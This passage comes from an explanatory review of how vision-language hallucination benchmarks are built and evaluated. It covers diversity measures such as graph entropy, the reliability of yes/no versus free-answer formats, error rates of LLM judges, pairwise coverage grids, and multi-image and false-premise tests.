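One version of the test used simulated vectors, which are random points arranged in clusters. Each cluster was a category, and larger clusters of these were the broad groups. The other version used sentences from English Wikipedia, with topics such as anthropology as the categories and wider domains such as the humanities as the groups. A small language model, MiniLM, turned the sentences into embeddings. The measures used only the embeddings, not the topic labels.

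Su and colleagues then checked whether each measure ranked the five datasets correctly. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the correct order and −1 for the reverse, and averaged it over five repetitions with different random draws.

Six measures reached an average of at least 0.9 on each of the three components with the simulated vectors, with little variation between repetitions, but none did with the Wikipedia sentences. Disparity was the hardest component in both versions, and on the sentences the measures also did worse on variety than on balance. Some scores were much lower on the sentences. For example, the disparity score of a measure based on the volume that the embeddings span fell from 1.00 to 0.24.

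None of the measures responded to just one component of diversity. If a builder adds 10,000 items and the diversity score rises, the builder can't tell from the score whether the new items added categories, evened out the existing ones or made them more different from one another. Where labels exist, it makes sense to report category counts as well.

Mean pairwise distance did reasonably well on the simulated vectors, but its average correlation roughly halved on the sentences. Su and colleagues advise against using it. The evidence for that advice is strong with MiniLM embeddings, but the results varied with the embedding model. With a larger model, Qwen3, the measure did reasonably well on variety and balance. With another, E5, it did well on balance but poorly on variety.

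### The lead of graph entropy

Graph entropy had the highest average on the sentences, 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi Score. To calculate it, an evaluator takes one item, divides its distance to each other item by the sum of all its distances, and calculates the entropy of these shares:

f_ij = d_ij / Σ_k d_ik

graph entropy = Σ_i (−Σ_j f_ij ln f_ij)

Graph entropy is highest when every item is equally far from all the others. In the set with two brown bears and two red kettles, each item's distances to the others are 0, 1 and 1. These become shares of 0, 1/2 and 1/2, which give an entropy of 0.69. In the set with all four combinations, the distances are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the entropy is 1.04. So graph entropy also distinguishes these two sets, even though their mean distance is the same.

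Graph entropy's lead was less secure for disparity, where its correlation fell from 0.80 with MiniLM to 0.50 with Qwen3. Su and colleagues therefore recommend measuring disparity with MST Dispersion, the total length of the shortest network of links that joins all the items. Its correlation for disparity averaged 0.70 across three embedding models, compared with 0.61 for graph entropy, but they describe it as the best available option rather than a reliable one.

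A more basic problem is that graph entropy divides each distance by a sum of distances, so doubling every distance leaves the result unchanged. Four shades of blue, all equally close to each other, would get the same graph entropy as a bear, a kettle, a road sign and an X-ray, all equally far apart. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) lists monotonicity among the desirable properties of a diversity measure, meaning the score should rise when all the items move further apart, but graph entropy lacks this property.

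EmbDivBench might not reveal this. To test disparity, it spreads 50 categories over a growing number of broad groups. This makes the distances larger on average, but also more even, and graph entropy responds to the evenness. Graph entropy's success in the test is therefore weak evidence that it can measure how different a benchmark's categories are.

Graph entropy, like MST Dispersion, grows with the number of items, so comparing SHALE with Dysca on either measure would require random samples of equal size from the two benchmarks.

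Su and colleagues did not test images, so their ranking of measures may not hold for image benchmarks. Their sentences were also noisy. Of the 750 checked, 17.9% did not fit their assigned topic, although the noise was similar across the datasets in each series. The test also covers only the order of datasets that differ by wide steps, such as 10 topics and 20, so a measure that passes might still fail to separate two benchmarks of similar diversity.

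Builders of generated benchmarks could repeat the test with pictures fairly easily, since they choose the categories. For example, they could generate three sets of 1,000 pictures, showing 10, 20 and 40 kinds of object, and check whether a diversity measure ranks the sets in the right order.

### Claims without measurements

Few dataset builders measure diversity this carefully. Zhao and colleagues reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose papers presented them as diverse, and only 52.9% explicitly justified the need for diverse data. The same claim can also mean different things. Two of the datasets claimed diverse weather conditions, but one had nine categories of weather and the other three.

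For 48.5% of the datasets, the papers reported how well a new model performed on the data. This is indirect evidence at best, because a model's performance may improve for reasons unrelated to diversity. Other papers relied on the size of the dataset. The paper on JHU-Crowd, a collection of crowd photographs, says that the large number of images makes it more diverse. Zhao and colleagues reply that diversity doesn't follow automatically from scale, and Dysca's 9,373 questions about gender illustrate this.

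The review ended in September 2022, before the benchmarks discussed here appeared, but lists such as "12 aspects and six domains" have the weakness it describes.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that dataset builders say which kind of diversity they mean and choose quantities that represent it. Their main example is Segment Anything, a collection of 11 million photographs. Its builders recorded the country where each picture was taken, that country's income level, and the number, size and shape of the objects in the picture. Some of these records may be wrong, since a program inferred the country from the caption and "Georgia" can mean a country or a US state, but they let readers check the claim that the collection is diverse.

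Similar figures would be useful for hallucination benchmarks. In ODE, for example, the number and size of objects in each picture would show how simple the scenes are. Builders should calculate these figures after filtering, because filtering may remove the more crowded pictures.

### Why diverse items can miss the point

These measures all describe only the dataset, so a high score doesn't make a benchmark useful for a given purpose. Adding a 52nd artistic style might well raise Dysca's Vendi Score, but a lower-scoring set of only X-rays would serve a hospital better.

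Diversity of one kind can also hide a lack of another. The original Visual Question Answering dataset, an early collection of questions about pictures, was meant to have diverse questions and included many types, but the answers varied less than the wording. Zhao and colleagues note that a model could often be right without the picture by answering "yes" whenever a question began with "Do you see a".

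The simplest way to raise diversity is to combine ingredients at random. Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, use a measure that rewards this. SynAE is a framework for checking synthetic tests of AI agents, in this case text-based assistants that call software tools. Its attribute diversity is the entropy of the combinations of properties that the user specifies, such as "museum" and "Austin" for a travel request:

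attribute diversity = −Σ p_i ln p_i, where p_i is the share of items with combination i

This is the logarithm of the effective number of combinations. It reaches its maximum, ln C, when all C possible combinations are equally common.

Real situations are almost never spread evenly across all combinations of attributes. Dysca has 67 animals, eight colours and 20 backgrounds, which make 10,720 combinations. A dataset with maximum attribute diversity would contain as many purple cats on Mars as black cats on a lawn. A dataset that matched the frequencies in people's photographs would have lower entropy, and increasing attribute diversity beyond that level would make the mix of combinations less realistic.

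*SynAE* shows the same conflict between diversity and realism. Wang and colleagues hid random words in real requests to a travel assistant and had a language model fill the gaps. The more words they hid, the more diverse the requests became and the less they resembled the real ones. But both diversity and realism fell when the researchers filled a dataset with copies of one request, so low realism doesn't always come with high diversity.

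Random substitution can also make items invalid. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced keywords in a dataset to add requests for types of attraction that had too few. One request for art attractions became a request for sporting ones, but a later question in the conversation was still whether the user preferred museums or concerts. The combined diversity score rose from 0.48 to 0.65, while the share of valid items fell from 100% to 82%.

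Having GPT-4o-mini write complete new conversations worked better than swapping keywords. Diversity reached 0.70, close to the 0.72 of the original balanced data, and 99% of the items were valid. Similarity to the real data was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. The exact validity percentages are uncertain because a language model judged validity, but swapping keywords reduced validity much more than rewriting did.

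Some prompts, perhaps one for a purple bus, are ones the image generator can't draw properly, and these are the equivalent of mismatched conversations. If a filter removes the failed pictures, the final dataset is less diverse than its list of prompts.

Unusual combinations are still valuable in a hallucination benchmark. A model that correctly describes a bus as purple has probably used the image, whereas it could describe a banana as yellow from associations learned in training. ODE includes random and fictional pairs of objects for a similar reason. A builder can keep such items and report their scores separately from those on common combinations, so that readers don't mistake errors on unusual scenes for errors on ordinary ones.

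## Yes/no questions compared with free answers

A benchmark can pair a picture of a purple bus with a yes/no question ("Is the bus purple?"), a multiple-choice question about the bus's colour, or a request to describe the scene. The first two are easy to write and score. But people who use these models mostly ask open questions and read the whole reply. Free answers can be correct in many wordings and can contain errors unrelated to the question, so a person or another model has to judge them.

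Cost is becoming a weaker argument for fixed options. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) had language models compare free answers with a reference answer on two text-only benchmarks. With most of the graders they tried, this cost no more in total than multiple choice, because the tested models wrote longer replies when they had options. It is harder to tell which format gives the more trustworthy score.

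### Four checks on six benchmarks

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Measurers*, borrowed methods that psychologists use to check their own tests. (Some of the same researchers later built SHALE.) Their framework, HQM, has four indicators:

- test-retest reliability: the correlation between models' scores in two runs of the same test with different random seeds
- parallel-forms reliability: the correlation between models' scores on the original test and on a reworded version
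- content validity: the share of sampled items whose content and reference answers are correct
- criterion validity: the correlation between the automatic scores and human judgements of the same responses

They applied HQM to six benchmarks, counting the two parts of AMBER separately, and used 20 checkpoints (trained versions) of nine models.

| Benchmark | Format | Test-retest | Parallel forms | Content | Criterion |
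|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| POPE | Yes/no | 0.9996 | 0.3563 | 0.84 | 0.9634 |
| AMBER | Yes/no | 0.9986 | 0.3636 | 0.90 | 0.9321 |
| AMBER | Captions | 0.9378 | 0.5333 | 0.74 | 0.8774 |
| OpenCHAIR | Captions | 0.9896 | 0.5510 | 0.76 | 0.6818 |
| MMHal | Free questions | 0.8829 | 0.8833 | 0.79 | 0.7518 |
| GAVIE | Free questions | 0.9091 | 0.9136 | 0.88 | 0.7938 |

POPE's scores are almost perfectly reproducible, but they correlate at only 0.36 with scores on the reworded version. With 20 checkpoints, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.69, so the true correlation could be zero.

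POPE's high criterion validity shows that it marks yes/no answers properly, but not that a model with a good POPE score will describe pictures accurately. The human judges assessed the same short answers as the program, and a "yes" to whether a picture contains a fork leaves little room for disagreement.

MMHal and GAVIE, by contrast, hold up well under rewording, but they agree less well with human judgments and their scores vary more between runs. Yan and colleagues attribute these weaknesses to the judge, GPT-4o, which had to grade how badly each response hallucinated. In GAVIE, one model ranked second in one run and fell out of the top five in the other.

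The wording of a prompt can also change how long a caption is, and with it the hallucination score. Changing "Describe the image." to "Provide a description of the image." cut one InstructBLIP version's average caption from 105 words to 10 and its CHAIR score on AMBER from 15.1% to 3.7%. A ten-word caption mentions only the most obvious objects, which a model is least likely to get wrong.

### What happened when the questions were reversed

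For the yes/no benchmarks, Yan and colleagues created the reworded version by negating each question, which reverses the right answer. "Is there a fork in the image?" would become something like "Is there no fork in the image?" They published these POPE results for four of the checkpoints:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | "Yes" answers (%) | Accuracy, reversed (%) | "Yes" answers, reversed (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
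| Qwen-VL-7B | 79.1 | 32.5 | 50.0 | 2.1 |
| Otter | 66.1 | 75.9 | 46.1 | 80.4 |
| MiniGPT4-Llama2 | 54.8 | 88.3 | 46.3 | 81.8 |
| MiniGPT4-Vicuna-7B | 54.8 | 20.2 | 49.7 | 18.4 |

Qwen-VL-7B answered "no" to 98% of the reversed questions. Half of them had "no" as the right answer, so its accuracy was 50%.

The model already leaned towards "no" on the original questions. Let h be the share of present objects for which it said "yes", and f the share of absent ones. Half of POPE's questions are of each kind, so:

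- share of "yes" answers = (h + f)/2 = 0.325
- accuracy = (h + 1 − f)/2 = 0.791

Solving these gives h = 0.62 and f = 0.03. Qwen-VL-7B missed 38% of the objects that were present and reported 3% of the absent ones as present. Nearly all of its errors were omissions, which accuracy counts the same as hallucinations.

Yan and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to response bias, a tendency to give the same answer whatever the question. Bias is surely part of the cause, but negation also makes the questions harder. Answering "No" to "Is there no fork?" can mean either that there is no fork or that there is one. Bias alone can't explain why Otter and MiniGPT4-Llama2 fell to about 46%, since a model that ignored the picture would get about half of a balanced test right, while one that overlooked the negation would do worse. The correlation of 0.36 therefore reflects both bias and difficulty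 with negation. BEAF tests bias more cleanly by keeping the question and changing the picture.

The direction of the bias also depends on the question and on training. *H-POPE* (2024) found that models leaned towards "yes" when asked whether an object was present but mostly towards "no" when asked about its attributes. In *VaPR* (2025), versions of the newer Qwen2.5-VL still favoured "yes", and a further round of training pushed models towards "no". *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) measures the bias as the share of "yes" answers minus the share of questions for which "yes" is right. For Qwen-VL-7B on POPE, this is −17.5 percentage points. Benchmark builders could publish this figure beside accuracy without further testing.

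Even extracting a "yes" or "no" from a model can go wrong. Some programs ignore the written reply and compare the probabilities the model gives to two entries in its vocabulary. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, tested this with LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose vocabulary has separate entries for "yes", "Yes" and the same words after a space. One program compared the lower-case entries without a space, which the model never produced in 9,000 questions. On adversarial POPE, this gave an F1 of 76.1 and counted 76% of answers as "yes". Including the entries the model did use raised the F1 to 82.2 and lowered the share of "yes" answers to 45%.

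The model's answers were identical in both cases. The 6-point difference is larger than the improvement on adversarial POPE that five of six surveyed papers reported for their methods of reducing hallucination. None of the six papers describes how answers were extracted, so this mistake could have affected any of their results, though there is no evidence that it did.

### HQH and its scoring rule

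Yan and colleagues built their own benchmark, HQH, from questions with free answers. They took images from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, and had a language model write questions and reference answers from the annotations. People then reviewed every item. HQH has 4,000 items, 500 for each of eight perception aspects: existence, count, colour, action, spatial relation, comparison, environment and text.

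GPT-4o judges each response in two steps instead of giving it a grade. It decides whether the main answer matches the reference, then counts any further claims that contradict the image. This gives three scores:

- main hallucination rate = responses with a wrong main answer / all responses
- extra hallucinations = false additional claims / all responses
- overall hallucination rate = responses with a wrong main answer or a false additional claim / all responses

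Suppose a model is asked what colour the bus is and replies, "Purple. It is parked beside a lake." If the bus is purple but there is no lake, the response still counts towards the overall hallucination rate even though the main answer is right.

GLM-4V-9B had a slightly lower main rate than GPT-4o (32.1% compared with 33.0%), but it made about twice as many false additional claims, so its overall rate was higher (42.2% compared with 37.0%). A yes/no test that scores only the chosen answer would miss those additional claims.

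HQH scored 0.998 for test-retest reliability, 0.986 for parallel forms and 0.956 for criterion validity. These scores are excellent, but Yan and colleagues were rating their own benchmark with their own framework. They also negated POPE's questions but only rephrased HQH's with synonyms, so the gap between POPE's 0.36 and HQH's 0.99 for parallel forms exaggerates the advantage of free answers. MMHal and GAVIE are fairer comparisons because they had the same kind of rewording and the same judge as HQH. HQH still scored clearly higher than both, which suggests that checking an answer against a reference works better than asking the judge for a grade.

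The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their hallucination rates are weak evidence about current models. Newer models may also handle negated questions better.

### How much of the gap between formats is guessing

In SHALE, 21 models averaged 84.9% on discriminative items and 69.6% on generative ones. Yan and colleagues conclude that generative tasks are harder. But a model can guess the answer to a yes/no question half of the time, while it can almost never guess a free answer. The table therefore applies the same correction for guessing as for the resistance rate to the average score in each format:

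| Format | Average (%) | Chance level (%) | Corrected (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Yes/no | 85.5 | 50 | 71 |
| Multiple choice | 84.3 | 25 | 79 |
| Free question | 71.2 | 0 | 71 |
| Caption | 68.0 | 0 | 68 |

After correcting for guessing, yes/no questions are no easier than free ones. Models still score about 8 points higher on multiple-choice questions than on free ones, down from 13 before the correction. The multiple-choice comparison is especially informative because SHALE's free questions are its multiple-choice questions without the options. The correction assumes that a model either knows the answer or picks an option at random, but a model that can rule out two of four options will guess correctly more often than that.

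The options themselves can also help a model find the right answer. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model to pick the right option without seeing the question. On MMMU-Pro, an image benchmark with ten options per question, it got 51% right without seeing the questions or the images. SHALE is probably less vulnerable to this, because its wrong options come from the same pools as the right ones.

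The scoring rules also differ. A caption in SHALE fails if the judge finds any hallucination in it, so longer captions can fail more often even when their claims are just as accurate. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, a one-claim answer passes 95% of the time and a ten-claim caption only 60% of the time.

Models can rank differently on the two formats, and neither guessing nor a uniform scoring rule can explain this. InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B scored 71.5% on discriminative items, 15 points below InternVL2-8B, but 72.9% on generative ones, almost 9 points above it. The caption experiment showed that InstructBLIP models sometimes give very short descriptions, which may have raised the generative score. To check, an evaluator would need the length of each model's responses or the number of claims in them.

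Dysca includes a measure of how much a model's score depends on the question type. Zhang and colleagues first correct the true-or-false and multiple-choice scores for guessing, then calculate their variance:

- T = 100 × (true-or-false accuracy − 50) / 50
- M = 100 × (multiple-choice accuracy − 25) / 75
- sensitivity = [(T − A)² + (M − A)²] / 2, where A is the average of T and M

A model that scores 80% on true-or-false questions and 70% on multiple choice has T = M = 60 and a sensitivity of 0. If it scored 80% on both, M would be 73.3 and the sensitivity 44.

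The formula simplifies to (T − M)²/4, so twice the square root of the sensitivity gives the gap between the corrected scores:

| Model | Sensitivity | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| XComposer2-VL | 20.9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 67.4 | 16 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 439.6 | 42 |
| Emu2-Chat | 2,497.9 | 100 |

Chance levels don't explain these gaps, which remain after correction. But Emu2-Chat's 100-point gap would require either a perfect score in one format and pure guessing in the other, or a score below chance. Visual ability can hardly differ that much between two questions about the same pictures, so a fixed preference for one option or a problem with extracting the answers is more likely.

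The measure leaves out Dysca's free answers. Zhang and colleagues score these by calculating how similar a model's description of a picture is to the prompt that produced the picture. "A yellow kettle on the lawn" is very similar to "a white kettle on the lawn", so this method may barely penalise a hallucinated colour.

### When a language model is the judge

An LLM judge can recognise a wrong colour, but its accuracy depends on the information it receives. Chandak and colleagues measured how well judges agreed with correct marking on mathematics problems, using a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.72 without a reference answer and 0.98 with one. Generated benchmarks have a reference for the question, but often not for everything else a model might mention.

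Some validation results for images are good. In *HALP* (2026), GPT-4's verdicts matched the consensus of three experts on 97% of 200 examples. But if a model hallucinates in 6% of its answers, wrong verdicts on 3% of the answers could change the measured rate by half.

The kind of error matters as much as the number. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared text-only judges on 2,675 responses that people had checked against source documents. Two judges had the same balanced accuracy, 82.7%, which is the average of their accuracy on hallucinated and on clean responses:

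| Judge | Missed hallucinations (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9 | 28.8 |
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5 | 3.2 |

These judges would report very different hallucination rates. If h is the true rate, m the share of hallucinations that the judge misses and f its false-alarm rate, then:

measured rate = h(1 − m) + (1 − h)f

For a model that hallucinates in 20% of its responses, GPT-6 Sol would report about 42% and Perplexity Decider about 16%.

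An evaluator who knows m and f from a sample with human labels can solve the formula for h:

h = (measured rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a more elaborate method to build judges' error rates into the estimate, and lets those rates vary between groups of responses. That matters because a judge's error rates may differ between models. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five judges checked 200 responses from each of two small models acting as a dental hygiene coach. The share of responses flagged as hallucinated ranged from 3.5% to 39%, depending on the judge and the model. GPT-6.1 Sol, the strictest judge, flagged one model's responses far more often than the other's. Without expert labels, nobody could tell whether it had found real errors that the other judges missed.

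Changing the judge may affect a ranking less than it affects individual verdicts. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) replaced one judge with another and found that the ranking of methods for predicting hallucinations mostly held, with rank correlations of at least 0.91, although for one model the two judges agreed on only 72% of responses.

### Checking the claims one by one

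Judges can more easily check one claim at a time. *HalluScan* (2026) has the judge split a response into claims and calculates the share that the evidence supports. The hallucination score is 1 minus this share. Unlike an all-or-nothing verdict, this score doesn't automatically penalize long answers, but a model can still get a perfect score by saying only "There is a bus." *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026) therefore pairs each hallucination measure with a measure of how informative the same response is.

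*Trust but Verify*, by Prabhu, Purushwalkam and colleagues, introduces PROVE, a benchmark that measures both. They began with photographs that people had described in about 136 words each. A language model had turned each description into a scene graph, a list of objects, attributes and relations such as (puppy, count, four). GPT-4o then wrote questions and answers about each graph, and a short program to look up each answer in the graph. Prabhu and colleagues discarded a question if its program failed or returned a different answer. Further filtering left 10,600 questions.

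The programs check only the reference answers. To score a model's free answer, another language model converts it into a graph, and a program compares the graphs:

- helpfulness = share of the facts in the reference answer that the response contains
- truthfulness = share of the facts in the response that match the scene graph or the image

Facts already in the question don't count towards helpfulness. Suppose the question is how many puppies there are, and the model answers "There are four labradoodle puppies". The answer contains three facts: there are puppies, there are four of them and they are labradoodles. If all three are right, the answer scores 100% for both helpfulness and truthfulness. If the puppies were poodles, helpfulness would stay at 100%, but truthfulness would fall to 67%. A judge with only a short caption might penalise the breed even when it was right.

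GPT-4o was the most helpful of 12 models, scoring 57.9% for helpfulness against 50.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but LLaVA was slightly more truthful (87.3% against 85.7%). The gap in truthfulness was wider for questions that asked for a description (2.6 points) than for those that asked for a specific detail (1.0 point). Prabhu and colleagues conclude that more helpful models often hallucinate more.

Their results support the weaker conclusion that a more helpful model isn't necessarily more truthful, so a benchmark should report both. Across the 12 models, helpfulness and truthfulness had a correlation of +0.1, whereas a general trade-off would make it clearly negative. Without Qwen2-VL-2B, which did poorly on both, the correlation would be about −0.25, which is still weak evidence of a trade-off with 11 models.

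PROVE's scores correlated more strongly with human ratings than those of three LLM judges did. Its correlations were 0.81 for helpfulness and 0.57 for truthfulness, while the judges reached at most 0.58 and 0.32. But all three judges were small models and don't represent what a strong judge can do now.

Comparing the graphs also produces errors, because it relies on embeddings, which can place a wrong detail close to the right one. When GPT-4o read a pocket watch as 10:10 instead of 8:30, its answer got a helpfulness score of 73.7. On average, PROVE overestimates truthfulness by 11%, mainly because the model that checks facts against the image accepts too many of them. The 12 models' truthfulness scores span only about 5 points, so small differences between them could come from scoring errors.

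## Which situations a benchmark leaves out

A model can fail in situations for which a benchmark has no items. An evaluator can look for these gaps by drawing up a grid in which each dimension is a factor that might matter, such as the kind of visual detail or the question format, and each cell is one combination of values. If the grid describes the target population, coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one item.

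### SHALE as a grid

SHALE has 18 categories (12 perception aspects and six domains), four question formats and 11 conditions (ten disturbances and one undisturbed). That makes 18 × 4 × 11 = 792 cells, such as yes/no questions about counts in blurred pictures. If its roughly 30,000 items were spread evenly, each cell would have about 38. For a model that scored 85% in one cell, the standard error would be √(0.85 × 0.15 / 38), or 5.8 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 74% to 96%.

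For generative tasks, Yan and colleagues report results only on undisturbed pictures and under the four image disturbances. Free-form questions and captions therefore lack six of the 11 conditions, which leaves at least 2 × 6 × 18 = 216 cells empty, or 27% of the grid. Of these, 36 cannot be filled, because the condition makes wrong options more similar and these tasks have no options. The other 180 are real gaps. For example, a misleading sentence such as "There seems to be a squirrel in the forest" could precede a request for a caption as easily as a multiple-choice question. Such sentences cut average accuracy on discriminative items by 34 points, but SHALE does not report their effect on captions.

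Another 60 cells are probably empty, because the factual questions ask a model to judge a claim or pick the true claim from several, and neither task is generative. The filled cells also differ in size. Sports seems to have 32 undisturbed items, so an even split between yes/no and multiple-choice questions would put 16 in each cell, with a margin of about 17 points.

The grid also leaves out combinations of aspect and domain, because it puts both in a single list. Each SHALE item tests either an aspect, such as colour, or a domain, such as sports, so no item tests whether a model can count the players on a pitch or say which of two politicians is on the left. There are 72 such combinations. If aspect and domain were separate factors, the full grid would have 3,168 cells, and 30,000 items would provide only about nine per cell.

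### Covering pairs instead of every cell

Software testers have long had the same problem. A program with ten settings and four values for each has over a million combinations. Instead of testing them all, testers often aim for pairwise coverage, where for any two settings, every pair of values occurs together in at least one test. They reason that few bugs depend on a combination of three or more settings.

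For SHALE's three factors, 198 of the 792 cells would be enough. No plan can use fewer, because each of the 18 categories must be paired with each of the 11 conditions. If the categories, conditions and formats are numbered from zero, category i under condition j can use format (i + j) mod 4, the remainder after dividing i + j by 4. Each category then appears in all four formats, and so does each condition. The plan needs a small change to avoid the impossible cells. With 30,000 items, each cell would have about 152, and the margin would fall from 11 points to under 6.

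The reduction grows with the number of factors. Adding two more factors, the number of pictures (three values) and the degree of pressure in the prompt (five values), would raise the grid from 792 cells to 11,880, but 198 well-chosen combinations could still include every pair of values.

SHALE does quite well by this standard. Its three factors have 314 pairs of values, and it covers at most 302 of them (96%), since 12 pairs of format and condition are missing. Treating aspects and domains as separate factors adds 72 pairs, all of them missing, and lowers the figure to 78%.

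Pairwise coverage is less reassuring for AI models than for software. A program usually behaves the same way each time, so one test of a pair can expose a bug, but measuring a model's 15% failure rate takes dozens of items. The plan also leaves three-quarters of the cells untested. A model might count well in captions and cope with blur, yet miscount when it captions blurred pictures, and the tested cells could easily leave out that combination.

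### Where the gaps come from

A grid can reveal gaps only in the factors someone thought to include. SHALE's taxonomy has no category for an object's material or for questions that have no answer.

The pools from which elements are drawn leave gaps within each category. Some of SHALE's entities come from ImageNet labels, and the best-known ImageNet list has 1,000 categories, over 100 of which are dog breeds. The factual entities must have a Wikipedia summary, which excludes most local politicians and village festivals. Quality filters and the limits of image generators narrow the selection further.

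Benchmarks are also limited by their format. A typical item has one picture, one question and one answer, but people also send several photographs at once, return to earlier answers, or ask about something the picture doesn't show. Adding a second picture requires new templates, reference answers and checks, so it is harder than adding more single-picture items. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 go beyond the single-picture format, and their results give some idea of what the earlier tests missed.

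### Several pictures and video

Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) wrote 42,038 yes/no questions for *LIVE*, each about a set of four MSCOCO photographs. They grouped the photographs by their CLIP embeddings and formed 242 sets of similar photographs and 246 sets of very different ones. A program extracted objects, materials, colours, sentiments, actions and positions from the human captions, and a language model proposed plausible items that the photographs didn't contain. Each question asks about one to four of the photographs in a set, such as whether there is a red car in image A or image B. In the main test, the model being tested always receives all four.

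Diverse sets were generally harder than similar ones for the 11 models, but the published F1 scores for five of them suggest that this depends on the question:

| Model | One picture, similar set | One picture, diverse set | Two pictures, similar set | Two pictures, diverse set |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InternVL-2.5-26B | 87.0 | 87.1 | 88.1 | 78.4 |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 80.1 | 80.0 | 77.7 | 65.9 |
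| Mantis-8B | 85.9 | 85.3 | 82.3 | 75.2 |
| LLaVA-OV | 88.4 | 89.3 | 84.1 | 73.7 |
| LLaVA-IL | 88.4 | 87.7 | 88.3 | 87.4 |

Whether the four pictures in a set were similar made almost no difference when a question concerned only one of them, but four of the five models did 7 to 12 points worse on diverse sets than on similar ones when it concerned two. Qiao and colleagues attribute the difficulty of diverse sets to interference between unrelated visual cues, but the way they chose the items could also contribute. The program used items that all four captions shared if there were any, and otherwise used items from only some of the pictures. An object in a similar set is therefore more likely to appear in several pictures, which gives the model more than one chance to notice it.

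Many of the errors also seem to be omissions. On objects in diverse sets, InternVL-2.5-26B scored 84.3% accuracy and 81.5 F1. If the answer to half of the questions is "yes", as the balanced design suggests, these figures imply that the model found about 69% of the objects present and reported only about 1% of the absent ones. In similar sets it found about 85%, again with very few false reports. The estimates are rough because the published scores average several question types, but they suggest that additional pictures mostly made this model overlook objects.

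Larger sets of pictures made the task harder. Removing two irrelevant pictures from a set of four raised F1 on single-picture questions by 2.7 points on average. In an extension with five to ten pictures, accuracy fell as sets grew for nine of the 11 models when the pictures were similar, and for all 11 when they were diverse. Asking about more of the pictures in a set didn't always make the task harder, since accuracy often recovered when a question covered all four.

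*Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MIOH, which crosses four tasks (existence, count, attribute and position) with three ways of using several pictures (combining information from all of them, comparing them, and selecting the one that fits a description). Some combinations produce several distinct questions, so there are 26 question types in total. The benchmark also varies the number of pictures from two to ten, and includes small or partly hidden objects and scenes that suggest an absent object.

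The 29 models averaged 36.1% on MIOH's 3,484 questions. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 64.4% and GPT-5 63.1%. Models did worst when they had to select the picture that matched a description, averaging 34.2% overall and 26.7% when the description involved an attribute such as colour. Min and colleagues conclude that models often recognise that, say, a red car is somewhere in the set but can't tell which picture contains it. Guessing explains part of the difference, since it succeeds less often when there are several pictures to choose from.

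The models tested on LIVE averaged 83.4%, so two benchmarks that fill the same gap differ greatly in how bad they make the problem look. MIOH has more demanding formats and deliberately difficult pictures. Neither score estimates how often models make mistakes about people's holiday albums. MIOH also has few items for each question type. An even split would give each type 134 items, for a margin of error of about 8 points at the average score.

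In video, one mistake can lead to another. *DIQ-H* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2025) adds motion blur, sensor noise, compression and other faults to more than 500 video sequences, and a model answers questions as the video goes on. In the paper's example, a bad frame makes the model report a blue truck instead of a red car. The benchmark tests whether the model corrects itself once the picture is clear again.

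GPT-4o recovered from 78.5% of its errors and LLaVA-7B from 41.2%. LLaVA-7B's hallucination rate was 16.9% on clean sequences and 27.5% on degraded ones. All 16 models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do much better.

A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the early mistake caused the later one, because the questions a model gets wrong are likely to be harder than average even with clear frames. Asking the same questions about the clear frames alone would show whether the early mistake or the difficulty of the questions is responsible. Comparing models is also difficult, because each model gets different pictures. The software sets the strength of the degradation based on the model's accuracy and hallucination rate on the previous frame.

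### False premises and unreadable clocks

The correct answer to most benchmark questions is something the picture shows. HaloQuest was an early exception, and one of its questions asked about earrings that a man wasn't wearing. In *KnowHal* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026), half of the questions are of this kind, and each is paired with an ordinary one.

KnowHal covers 1,800 entities in ten domains, each with a photograph from a web search. Each entity has four questions with a true premise, about its identity, visible attributes, relation to something else in the picture, and a fact from Wikipedia. Four matching questions have a false premise, such as an object that isn't there or an action that nobody is performing. A model passes these only if it rejects the premise. Three annotators checked the questions and kept only samples that all three approved.

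Accuracy fell sharply for all 14 models when the premise was false. The last column shows the hallucination proneness score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the two accuracies:

| Model | True premise (%) | False premise (%) | Proneness (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 76.9 | 56.3 | 26.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 73.6 | 30.6 | 58.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54.1 | 33.3 | 38.4 |

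The proneness score has a similar flaw to SHALE's resistance rate. InternVL3.5-8B is less accurate than Gemini on both kinds of question, yet its proneness score is lower because its accuracy had less room to fall. Li and colleagues sensibly publish both accuracies alongside the score.

Questions about facts were the hardest. GPT-5.6-sol answered 60.4% of them correctly when the premise was true but rejected only 11.9% of the false premises. So for at least 48.5% of the entities, it got the true question right and the false one wrong. Ignorance of the entity can hardly explain these failures, although the false question may have been about a different fact. GPT-4o-mini judged the free-form answers to the false questions, and it agreed with people on 94.3% of 300 responses from one model. If it is about as reliable for other models, it made far too few mistakes to account for a drop of 43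 points.

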